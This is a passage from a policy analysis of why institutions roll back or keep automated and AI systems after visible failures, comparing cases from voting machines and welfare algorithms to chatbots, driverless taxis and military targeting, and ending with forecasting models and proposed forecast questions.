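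The military replaced Claude with other models rather than rolling back the technology. In a June court filing, the Pentagon's AI chief said that a version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, ran in Maven and supported targeting (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*). The change shows that the military could remove a language model from its targeting system within a few months, even in wartime, when its leaders wanted to. They had other suppliers ready and wanted to win a contract dispute, but after Minab they had no comparable reason to remove Maven.

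### Use after the failures

Surveys suggest that professionals kept adopting AI during these years. The American Bar Association found that 11% of lawyers used AI tools in 2023 and 30% in 2024. The American Medical Association found that 38% of doctors used AI in 2023 and 66% in 2024. In a survey published in 2026, about six in ten of the 112 federal judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work.

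The lawyers' figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the invented citations came to light after 2024. The judges answered later, but nobody had asked the same question before the two rulings were withdrawn, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. All three surveys also count people who tried a tool only once, and the medical survey covers many kinds of AI besides chatbots. A lawyer who now looks up every citation may still use the chatbot but no longer save much time.

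Use did fall at some institutions. Tessa's users lost it overnight, and New York's businesses were to lose their chatbot. Some school districts that copied New York's ban may have kept it longer than New York did. Growth might also have been faster without the failures, particularly in hospitals and law firms that waited for a policy before buying anything. But any such effect was too small to reverse the growth recorded in the surveys. Among the institutions described here, only the charity that ran Tessa withdrew a generative AI system within days of its failure.

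## What separates rollback from entrenchment

Some collections of abandoned systems are larger than the nine groups of cases described so far. They suggest more causes, but they also show how much the findings depend on how researchers choose cases.

### Collections of abandoned systems

In 2020, Redden and colleagues asked experts and searched documents for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Of the 61 they found, 31 were already in use, nine ended after a pilot, three ended during development, and 18 were blocked by bans or moratoriums, apparently before any use.

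Officials' own doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, critical media investigation in 24 and legal action in 19. The counts overlap because they include every factor that seemed to influence each decision. The legal action cases were nine bans passed by city councils and ten legal challenges, eight of them successful.

Systems already in use often faced outside pressure. Of the 31 in use, 17 had drawn critical coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. Michigan, for example, used software for two years to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, despite known errors. It stopped after federal pressure and a lawsuit, and in 2017 the state legislature required humans to make these decisions.

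Johnson and colleagues studied campaigns instead of cancellations. Of their 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 ended with an organisation abandoning the system. They describe six phases, which can repeat or drop out. People discover the system or the harm it does, diagnose the problem, and disseminate what they have found. A dialogue with the owner follows, then a decision. In the last phase, "death", the owner winds the system down and the people it harmed seek redress. Seven factors affected whether and how quickly a system fell:

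- whether the people affected use the algorithm themselves or are only subject to it
- what its owner hopes to gain from it
- how much else depends on it
- whether the public knows about it
- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
- whether lawmakers and regulators will act, and who is liable for harm

Most owners who abandoned a system did so voluntarily. Courts forced some of the others to, but this took several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's home care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before the state settled. Owners who dealt with their critics privately were less likely to give up a system. Australia's welfare department handled Robodebt in much the same way, giving in to one appellant at a time.

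### Why the collections give no base rate

Neither collection shows how often a failure leads to withdrawal. Redden and colleagues looked only for systems that had ended. Johnson and colleagues included systems that survived, but only where somebody had called for their withdrawal, and they chose cases for variety and good documentation.

They also counted a product as abandoned if a single user had dropped it. PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, therefore counts as abandoned, although dozens of American police departments had contracts for it. Applied strictly, the rule could also count Epic's sepsis alarm as abandoned because some hospitals turned it off, even though more organisations had it in 2025 than in 2021.

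A newer collection seems closer to a base rate. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public repository of AI incidents and controversies and found that organisations had abandoned the system in 91 of its 2,109 entries, or about 4%. But the repository relies on volunteers and public reports, so it may miss withdrawals that nobody wrote about. Some entries don't concern an AI system, and others are so recent that the owners may not have decided whether to abandon theirs. Chappidi and Singh also left out systems that came back, so the 91 omit some rollbacks.

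The three shares are therefore 100%, 60% and 4%, and the differences come largely from how the researchers drew up their lists.

The lack of data on surviving systems also makes it hard to learn what causes cancellation. Suppose public bodies use 1,000 automated systems and cancel 31, of which 17 had drawn critical coverage. If 500 of the 969 survivors had also drawn such coverage, the cancellation rate would be 3.3% with coverage and 2.9% without it, so coverage would hardly matter. If only 50 survivors had, the rates would be 25% and 1.5%. Data on the cancelled systems alone can't distinguish these two cases.

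### The cases side by side

The table lists the answers to the six questions for 18 cases from the nine groups. Times run from the first wide publicity about the failure to the decision, unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Case | Fallback | Who could stop it | Who was harmed | Harm measured | Forced disclosure | Cost of leaving | Outcome and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting machines | Paper | State secretary | No known victims; campaigners acted | No, flaw shown | Yes | Low for the ministry | Rollback, 1 year |
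| Swiss online voting, 2019 | Post and polling stations | Federal officials, supplier | No known victims | No, flaw shown | Code already public | Low | Pause, under 3 weeks; return after 4 years |
| Basel online voting, 2026 | Post, slow from abroad | Canton | 2,048 voters | Yes | Incomplete | Low for the canton | Pause, days |
| Chicago video bail hearings | Courtroom upstairs | Chief judge | Defendants; lawyers acted for them | Yes | Yes | Low | Rollback, 2½ years from lawsuit |
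| US immigration video hearings | Weak | Justice Department | Possibly immigrants, scattered | No | Audits, not of outcomes | High | Entrenchment, 9 years after auditors' advice |
| Illinois child protection score | Staff judgement | Director | Children | No, errors obvious | No | Low | Rollback, within the month |
| Oregon child protection score | Standard questions | Department | Families, scattered | Not in Oregon | No | Low | Rollback, weeks |
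| Allegheny child protection score | Staff judgement | County | Families, who can't see scores | Disparity, yes | Mostly voluntary | High for reputation | Kept and repaired, over 4 years |
| Robodebt | Slow manual checks | Ministers | Recipients, one at a time | Internally | Late, through courts | High | Rollback, almost 3 years |
| English exam grades | Teachers' grades | Ministers, regulator | Students, all at once | Each student could see it | Not needed | Low at the time | Rollback, 4 days |
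| Epic sepsis alarm | Older, cruder alerts | Each hospital | Patients, unaware | Accuracy only | No | Moderate | Slow repair, over 4 years |
| Cedars-Sinai ordering | Paper | Hospital | Doctors, organised | No | No | Low, despite past spending | Rollback, 3 months from launch |
| Pittsburgh ordering | Paper | Hospital | Children; families unaware | Yes, 3 years late | No | Uncertain | Repair, before publicity |
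| Cruise taxis | Other taxis | State regulator | One pedestrian | On video | Yes | Low for the regulator | Pause, 3 weeks; closure after 14 months |
| Waymo on freeways | City streets, other taxis | State regulator | Road users at risk | Incidents recorded | Yes | Low | Narrowing, 6 days |
| Tessa chatbot | None needed | Charity | Users, with screenshots | No | Not needed | Low | Rollback, about a day |
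| New York's MyCity chatbot | Website, telephone | Mayor | Businesses, scattered | Reporters' tests | Not needed | Low | Decision to close, 22 months |
| Maven targeting system | Shrinking | Pentagon | Families in an enemy country | Deaths, not AI's part | Blocked so far | High | Entrenchment, 9 months |

### Which conditions go with a rollback

How hard it is to abandon a technology best separates rollback from entrenchment. In the four cases where leaving was hard, three institutions kept the technology and the Australian government took almost three years to give up Robodebt. Most institutions that could leave easily did so, or at least paused. Johnson and colleagues, whose list of factors includes dependency, similarly found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to drop than algorithms built into a bureaucracy. They also found that when courts struck down algorithms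 that allocated care, officials scrambled to build a replacement process.

This pattern is probably weaker than it looks, because it's easy to judge the cost of a rollback as low once you know the institution went through with it. If Cedars-Sinai had kept its ordering software, the reported $34 million cost would look like a good explanation for keeping it. Testing the pattern would require estimating the costs before knowing what the institution did. New York's chatbot is an exception even with hindsight, since the city could have closed it cheaply in 2024 but kept it running.

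A fallback seems to have made England's exit faster than Australia's, but it has less effect on whether an institution exits, because it doesn't give managers a reason to. Pittsburgh's staff had used paper orders until the day of the launch, and Allegheny's call screeners could work without a score, yet neither institution went back.

Rollback seems more likely when the office that can stop a technology wouldn't have to admit its own mistake. In almost every case a single office could have stopped the technology, so that power alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. The Dutch state secretary, New York's new mayor and California's vehicle regulator had not chosen the systems they acted against, whereas the Pentagon and Allegheny County had chosen theirs. The exceptions are Cedars-Sinai, which dropped software it had built, and England's exam regulator, which dropped its own model. Both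 faced organised groups whose cooperation or support they needed.

Rollback doesn't require victims to organise. The families scored by agencies in Illinois and Oregon never did, but both agencies stopped using their scores around the time of a newspaper investigation. In Chicago, lawyers acted for defendants. Organising isn't always enough either. Robodebt's recipients had a public campaign, Not My Debt, and still waited years. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were dropped faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. Tessa and the Allegheny score fit this pattern, but the algorithm used on England's students was dropped within days, even though they were its subjects, not its users.

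Careful measurement of harm doesn't separate the systems that were dropped from those that stayed. Researchers measured a rise in deaths at Pittsburgh, a racial disparity in Allegheny and poor accuracy in Epic's alarm, and all three systems stayed in use. Nobody had produced a statistical study of harm when the Dutch gave up voting machines, Cedars-Sinai dropped its software or the charity withdrew Tessa. Evidence that a non-specialist could check had more influence in these cases. Television viewers could understand a voting machine that played chess, and anyone could read Tessa's advice to eat less. Cook County is the main exception, but the study there came when a lawsuit was already going badly for officials.

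Forced disclosure matters mainly when the failure is hidden. Disclosure of Cook County's records and Cruise's full video changed what happened next, whereas students and chatbot users could see the failures without a subpoena. The power to demand information also helps only if it produces that information, and members of Congress have not yet obtained the Pentagon's findings on the Minab strike.

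Because the six conditions often occur together, the table can't show how much each one contributes.

### Rival explanations

Some systems might have ended even without a visible failure. Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise were expensive to run, and New York's mayor wanted to close a budget gap. The end of the two self-driving businesses is therefore much weaker evidence that crashes lead to rollback than the suspension of Cruise's permits is.

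Public records may also understate the role of money. Chappidi and Singh found that a shortage of resources was among the reasons in only 4 of their 91 public cases. They then surveyed 28 people who build or oversee AI systems, who described 17 projects that their organisations had dropped or, in their view, should have dropped. Nine of these involved a shortage of resources, and only three involved an ethical concern. Most of the 17 projects never reached the public, so the two groups aren't really comparable, but insiders are more likely than journalists to know that a budget ran out.

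An institution that doesn't want to admit harm can also cite its budget, so a rollback prompted by harm may look like one prompted by cost. When Stanford University gave up Alpaca, a language model that critics faulted for spreading misinformation, its spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of keeping it going. Cost can't explain the Dutch, Chicago or English decisions, though, because rolling back the technology brought those authorities no obvious saving.

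Some withdrawals happened because an emergency rule lapsed, as when American federal courts ended the public's remote access to many hearings. Someone counting withdrawals after 2020 could easily mistake these for responses to failure. The English exam model was also an emergency measure, but ministers dropped its grades while the emergency continued.

A change of government could explain the Dutch and New York cases, where new officials inherited the problem. It doesn't explain Robodebt, which ended under the same governing coalition that had introduced it, although the department had a new head. It also doesn't explain England, where the ministers who had defended the model on Thursday abandoned it on Monday. New officials can also favour a technology that their predecessors were more cautious about. Soon after becoming mayor of New York in 2022, Eric Adams said police could safely use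 facial recognition under existing rules, while his predecessor had urged more caution. Adams later kept the MyCity chatbot despite its errors.

### Police facial recognition bans

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. In 16 of the 61 cases that Redden and colleagues collected, government agencies had decided to stop or prevent its use. The researchers classed many of these as bans before use, but warned that police might already have tried the software through outside suppliers such as Clearview AI, which searches pictures taken from social media.

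Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 American cities that had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020, five more that did so in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023. Campaigners had relied on studies showing that the software recognised Black people less accurately, and the Black Lives Matter protests strengthened their arguments.

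Crime then rose while developers lobbied harder and the software improved. Homicide reports in New Orleans were 67% higher over two years than in the two years before, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). Federal tests showed large gains in accuracy across the industry. One set found little difference between skin tones, but another agency's tests still found that major tools disproportionately failed to match African Americans. Better accuracy addressed the complaint about wrong matches, but not the objection that accurate software makes it easier to track people.

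Virginia approved a ban on local police use of facial recognition and replaced it a year later. From July 2022 its police could use any tool that had scored at least 98% in a federal accuracy test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The new law barred live surveillance and the use of a match as probable cause for a warrant. California's 2019 ban covered only police body cameras and similar mobile devices, and state senators had added a clause that would end it on 1 January 2023. Opponents of facial recognition therefore needed a new law to keep the ban, whereas the end dates on California's remote hearings meant that supporters of the technology had to ask for renewal.

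New Orleans partly reversed its ban in July 2022, allowing police to use facial recognition only with a judge's approval and only for 39 violent crimes, as Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022) reported. The Washington Post revealed in 2025 that, despite these limits, officers had for two years secretly received live matches from Project NOLA, a private organisation with about 5,000 cameras, and that the matches had played a role in dozens of arrests.

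The police department then announced a pause. But *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails in which officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025, about seven months later. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the technology, and has no proof of use after that month. The department dismissed a complaint about the practice, reasoning that asking someone else to run a search was not a "use" of facial recognition.

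Police in Austin found a similar way around their city's restrictions. The city bars its employees from using facial recognition software or, with some exceptions, information obtained from it. Its officers nevertheless asked a neighbouring department that had no such rule for face matches 13 times, and some of those requests led to arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*.

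Dutch municipalities also wanted their voting machines back, but their ban has lasted almost twenty years. A city can't use banned machines in an election without everyone noticing, while an officer can email a photograph to a neighbouring force unnoticed. When outsiders impose a rollback on people who want to keep the technology, it therefore seems to last only if use of the technology is easy to see or regularly checked. Cedars-Sinai needed neither condition, because the people who would have used the software wanted it gone.

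Lawmakers have since favored limits on facial recognition over bans. By the end of 2024, 15 states had laws limiting police use (Laperruque, 2025, *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*). Still, Milwaukee's police banned the software "for now" in early 2026 after a hearing attended by more than 60 residents. Police leaders acknowledged there that the department had kept using it while a policy was still in draft (Wisconsin Examiner, 2026, *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*).

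### Returns under another name or vendor

A vendor can stay in business after losing a contract. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its vendor changed its name to Geolitica and replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with one about community policing, Johnson and colleagues report. SoundThinking, another police technology firm, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of the software. Los Angeles did roll back the technology, but other police forces could still buy it.

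The buyer can also keep the technology and change the vendor. Residents of Fresno, California, campaigned for almost a year against Flock cameras that read and record the number plates of passing cars. On 3 December 2026 the city council voted unanimously to replace them with 88 readers from a competitor, Axon, in a five-year deal worth about $26.6 million that also includes AI tools for handling non-emergency calls. Morano (2026), in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*, reports that residents had voiced equal concern about Axon's system. The council must still approve rules for the cameras before police switch them on, so Fresno may narrow their use, but it has not rolled back the technology.

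San Diego's council voted in November to remove its number-plate cameras altogether. Several members had changed their minds amid worries about privacy and police abuse, according to *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026). In Fresno, by contrast, Councilmember Mike Karbassi said he couldn't take away a tool that police had long used to solve violent crimes, because he did not want the possible consequences "on me". He feared being blamed for a crime that the cameras might have solved, and a council can face that blame however little it paid for the cameras.

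## Forecasting whether AI failures slow deployment

A forecaster can't use San Diego's or Fresno's vote to predict how many number-plate cameras American cities will buy next year. Inferring a sector's growth from one institution's decision is easier if the forecaster splits the question into steps and estimates a probability for each.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a formal version of this on the debate about AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three skilled general forecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views. They then estimated how much the answer to each question would inform the final forecast, which identifies the steps worth researching.

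### From one failure to a sector slowdown

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use an AI tool and the number doubles every year. What is the chance that a failure in the coming year makes new buyers hold back enough to cut that growth by at least a quarter? The percentages below are illustrative, and each assumes the steps before it have happened.

1. A serious failure becomes visible: 80%.
2. People blame it on the AI, not on staff or out-of-date records: 50%.
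3. Someone with the power to stop the system reviews it: 60%.
4. That hospital withdraws the tool: 50%.
5. Other hospitals follow: 20%.
6. New buyers hold back: 10% to 50%, depending on steps 3 to 5.

Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives a 12% chance that the hospital withdraws the tool. Buyers may also hold back when nobody has withdrawn anything, so the sixth step needs three probabilities, because multiplying further would miss those cases.

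| What happens after people blame the AI | Chance of getting there | Chance that buyers then hold back | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital keeps the tool | 28% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Only that hospital withdraws it | 9.6% | 25% | 2.4% |
| Other hospitals withdraw it too | 2.4% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Total | 40% | | 6.4% |

Multiplying straight through all six steps would give only the 1.2% in the third row.

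Halving the figure for step 1 or step 2, or all three figures for step 6, halves the answer to 3.2%. Halving step 3 or step 4 lowers it only to 5.2%, and halving step 5 lowers it to 6.1%. Step 1 is hardly in doubt in a large sector, so the answer depends mostly on whether people blame the AI (step 2) and how buyers react (step 6). The first four steps matter equally to whether the first hospital will withdraw the tool.

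The example may overstate the chance of withdrawal. It implies that 15% of visible failures end in withdrawal, while Chappidi and Singh found abandonment in only 4% of the incidents and controversies they searched. Using 4% lowers the chance of a slowdown only modestly, to 4.6%, because most of the risk in the example doesn't depend on withdrawal.

If the same odds held for five years, the chance of at least one slowdown would be 28%. But the years aren't independent. Hospitals that kept buying AI after one scandal will probably keep buying it after the next, and by then dropping it will cost more.

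### Withdrawals and hesitation

In the example, use would double from 1,000 hospitals to 2,000. If a tenth of those 2,000 then withdrew, 1,800 would be left, and use would still have grown by 80%. More generally:

growth = (1 + g × (1 − h)) × (1 − w) − 1

Here g is the growth the sector would have had without the failure, h is the share of would-be buyers who hold back, and w is the share of all users who withdraw at the end of the year.

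| Growth without a failure | If a tenth of users withdraw | If half of new buyers hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 41% | 27% | 21% |
| 10% | −1% | 5% |

Experts predicted that generative AI would assist 4% of American work hours in 2025 and 8% in 2027, according to the Manifold prediction market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. That is growth of about 41% a year, which is close to the middle row.

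When a sector is growing fast and many potential buyers hesitate after a failure, their hesitation slows deployment more than withdrawals by existing users do. Many probably would hesitate, because they can wait without dismantling a system or admitting a mistake. In a mature sector, withdrawals matter more because few new buyers remain.

Waiting may only postpone adoption. If half of the 1,000 new buyers wait a year, use reaches 1,500 hospitals instead of 2,000. If those 500 then buy alongside the 2,000 hospitals due to adopt the next year, use reaches 4,000, as it would have without the failure. A forecaster who measures only the first year will record a slowdown and miss the recovery.

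### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had an accident on 28 March 1979, and American utilities ordered no reactors between then and 2003. The accident is a standard example of a failure that stopped an industry, but the yearly figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* make it look less decisive.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors operable at the end |
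|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 | 55 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 | 78 |
| 1983–1990 | 0 | 20 | 112 |

Orders for new American reactors had fallen by 90% before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013), 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 also came before it. Their earlier post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), gives reasons to doubt that the accident was the main cause of the decline. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3%. In 1975, utilities had 35% more capacity than they needed at peak demand, compared with their usual target of 15% to 20%. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, a severe problem for plants that take years to build. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had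 no comparable accident.

GAO's *What Can Be Done to Revive the Nuclear Option?* (1989) puts the causes in much the same order: recession, then safety worries, then the accident. It adds that utilities cancelled about 90 coal and oil plants over the same period, which a nuclear accident can't explain.

GAO reports that the accident hardened public opposition and made the regulator much stricter. Power Magazine describes one utility that abandoned a reactor 5.6% complete, citing financial difficulties that stemmed from the accident and doubts about getting a licence. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the rise in operable reactors from 69 to 112 in the eleven years after the accident, but it is more plausible for reactors that nobody had yet ordered.

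The accident may also have prevented a recovery. Utilities were still ordering about three reactors a year from 1975 to 1978. At that rate, a single year without orders would be unusual, and 25 in a row practically impossible. But high interest rates and spare capacity could also have ended the remaining orders. Koomey and Hultman doubt that anyone will ever know exactly how much the accident contributed.

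For a forecaster, the choice of measure matters as much as the cause. The number of reactors in use grew until 1990, even though orders collapsed in 1975. Hospitals install software much faster than utilities build reactors, but a slowdown should still appear in new contracts before it appears in the number of users. Forecasters also need the trend from before the failure, because without it a decline that had already begun will look like a reaction.

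### Would an accident bring restraint?

Some people who work on AI policy hope that a limited disaster would act as a "warning shot" and make governments and companies more careful. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) covers how to prepare for such an event, including how a warning shot "can translate into useful changes," and suggests studying historical cases.

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held off because it might harm others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three such cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of the trials cite the Tuskegee syphilis study, decades after it ended.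 Regulators also have reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

According to the post, memorable disasters may have changed what people believe, or may just have been convenient arguments for people who were already opposed. It is also unclear who would have profited from the technologies that people gave up. Companies investing billions in AI clearly expect to profit, so they have more reason to resist restraint.

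In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that abandoned projects leave few traces, so people underestimate how often restraint happens. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. But he finds that some conditions that favoured restraint in the past are weak or absent for AI. Developers of the abandoned technologies often had no profitable product to sell during development, and sometimes one institution controlled the whole project or the public disliked the idea. Most of his cases also involve technologies that nobody had deployed widely, which are easier to give up than a tool hospitals already use.

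Others expect competition to keep AI failures from slowing deployment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. Each developer compares the payoffs from leading and following. In the model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so a warning shot that makes disaster look more harmful lowers both payoffs by the same amount and does not change the choice.

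A warning shot can speed up the race to deploy AI. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 10% chance. If the disaster would cause a loss of 100, going first reduces the expected loss by 5. If a warning shot raises the developer's estimate of the loss to 200, going first reduces the expected loss by 10, so the developer has more reason to race. In this model, a warning shot slows the race only if it leads to new rules, such as making developers pay for the harm they cause.

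This argument doesn't apply well to hospitals or courts. A hospital that switches off a dangerous alarm protects its own patients whatever other hospitals do. Dependence on these systems is a better reason to expect hospitals to keep them, as they did with the sepsis alarm.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that safety concerns already slow adoption where mistakes could do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also argue that unsafe companies lose out in the market, citing self-driving cars, where Cruise and Uber failed while Waymo led. On this view, a failure should cause little extra slowdown because institutions are already cautious.

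One of the examples in "AI as Normal Technology" weakens its argument. The essay cites Epic's sepsis alarm as evidence that complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. That is true, but hundreds of hospitals had adopted the alarm before outsiders tested it, and more organisations used it four years after the bad results. Driverless taxis also kept spreading after Cruise's crash. Caution may delay the first purchase without making buyers react much to a later failure. The essay leaves out military AI, so Maven's growth after Minab doesn't count against it.

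### What surveys and markets predict

Forecasters have spent more effort on whether AI will cause a disaster than on what institutions would do afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance of one by then.

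*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, produced much higher numbers. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. Examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, but the survey's estimates are still hard to reconcile with 16% for an event that could be far smaller. The two groups may have had different ideas of what counts as harm from AI.

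Forecasts of AI failures depend on how each question defines them. In January 2025, forecasters gave a 75% chance on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which asks about 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* explains that the criteria exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI. A crash like Uber's in Tempe, where the operator was looking away, might not count even if it killed 100 people. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts an incident only if it would not have happened without AI. Applying that test to the school strike in Minab would require knowing what commanders would have done without Maven.

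One market did cover how developers would react to an event. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* put the chance at 18% that a single event would make more than two major AI developers shift sharply towards alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend.

### How AI differs from the older cases

Suppliers can change AI software remotely, sometimes without the customer noticing. This makes repair cheaper and withdrawal less likely. The Dutch ministry had to seal thousands of voting machines, while Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet. But an unannounced update can introduce the same fault everywhere at once, and it makes an institution's earlier tests less informative.

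People can also use AI on their own, so an institution's formal ban, like the one on ChatGPT in New York's schools, may reduce use very little. A court can blame a lawyer for not checking a chatbot's answer, which makes people less likely to blame the software and stop using it. Conversely, staff can quietly ignore a tool that their employer still counts as in use.

The small number of suppliers, by contrast, increases the risk of a slowdown. If most hospitals rely on the same few models, one serious flaw could affect them all, as a flaw in Swiss Post's software affected four cantons. Raising step 5 in the example from 20% to 60% increases the chance of a slowdown only from 6.4% to 7.6%, but the slowdown could be much larger. Hospitals could switch suppliers only if another one were ready. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months because other models were available.

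Fast improvement in AI mostly favours continued use. A supplier can say that the failure involved an old version, as Allegheny County did with its score, and buyers who waited have a reason to come back. AI Impacts argues that nuclear power became harder to improve because fewer plants meant less learning. That should matter less for a general-purpose model, which can keep improving through use elsewhere while hospitals hold back. But people will also give better models more dangerous jobs, so the next failure could be worse.

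### Slower use and slower training

Proposals to slow the training of the most advanced models concern a different decision from whether to deploy existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race to build superintelligence would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Hospitals could all stop buying AI without affecting that race much, and a halt to training could leave them buying existing models as fast as before. AI Impacts is unsure how much limits on deployment would hold back dangerous systems, because developers may be able to build them with little deployment.

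Governments can also restrict a model's release or who may use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the suspension did not resolve the forecast. It applied to users based on their nationality, not on what they used the models for, so it was not a sector slowdown either.

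Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on how people use AI rather than on limiting who can build it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns that governments may be forced into harsher and less effective measures if they don't strengthen society's defences now. If so, a big enough accident could lead to limits on models even while ordinary use keeps growing.

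### Three questions with rules

The three questions below cover blame, withdrawal and how new buyers react. Hospitals don't have to announce that they have switched a tool off, so the withdrawal question is about driverless taxis, whose regulator publishes its decisions.

1. Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will a US federal or state agency publish a finding that an AI system contributed to a patient's death? The answer is yes if the agency calls the software AI or machine learning and lists its output, or its failure to give a warning, among the causes. It is still yes if the agency also blames staff. Lawsuits, settlements and news reports don't count.

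2. Between the same dates, will the California DMV suspend or revoke a company's entire permit for driverless commercial service? The order must stay in force for at least 30 days, even if that period ends in 2028. A ban from certain roads, like the one Waymo received in November 2026, doesn't count, and neither does a company's own decision to stop.

3. Will American hospitals adopt predictive AI less than half as fast in 2028 as in 2026? The pace is the yearly rise in the share of hospitals using it, divided by the share that did not use it the year before. The figures come from ASTP, the federal office for health technology. On the published figures of about 65% for 2023 and 71% for 2024, the pace was 6 divided by 35, or 17%. The question is void if the pace in 2026 was zero or negative, if ASTP changes the survey wording, or if it hasn't published all the figures for 2025 to 2028 by 30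 June 2030.

The third question divides by the number of hospitals that have yet to adopt, so that a slowdown in a nearly full market isn't mistaken for a reaction to failure. Forecasters should answer it twice, once assuming that the first question resolves yes and once assuming no. Someone who expects competition and dependence to sustain deployment despite failures should give nearly the same answer both times, while someone who expects visible failures to slow deployment should give a much higher answer assuming yes. The gap between the answers also partly reflects how much hospitals use AI, because agencies are more likely to find it at fault in years of heavier use.
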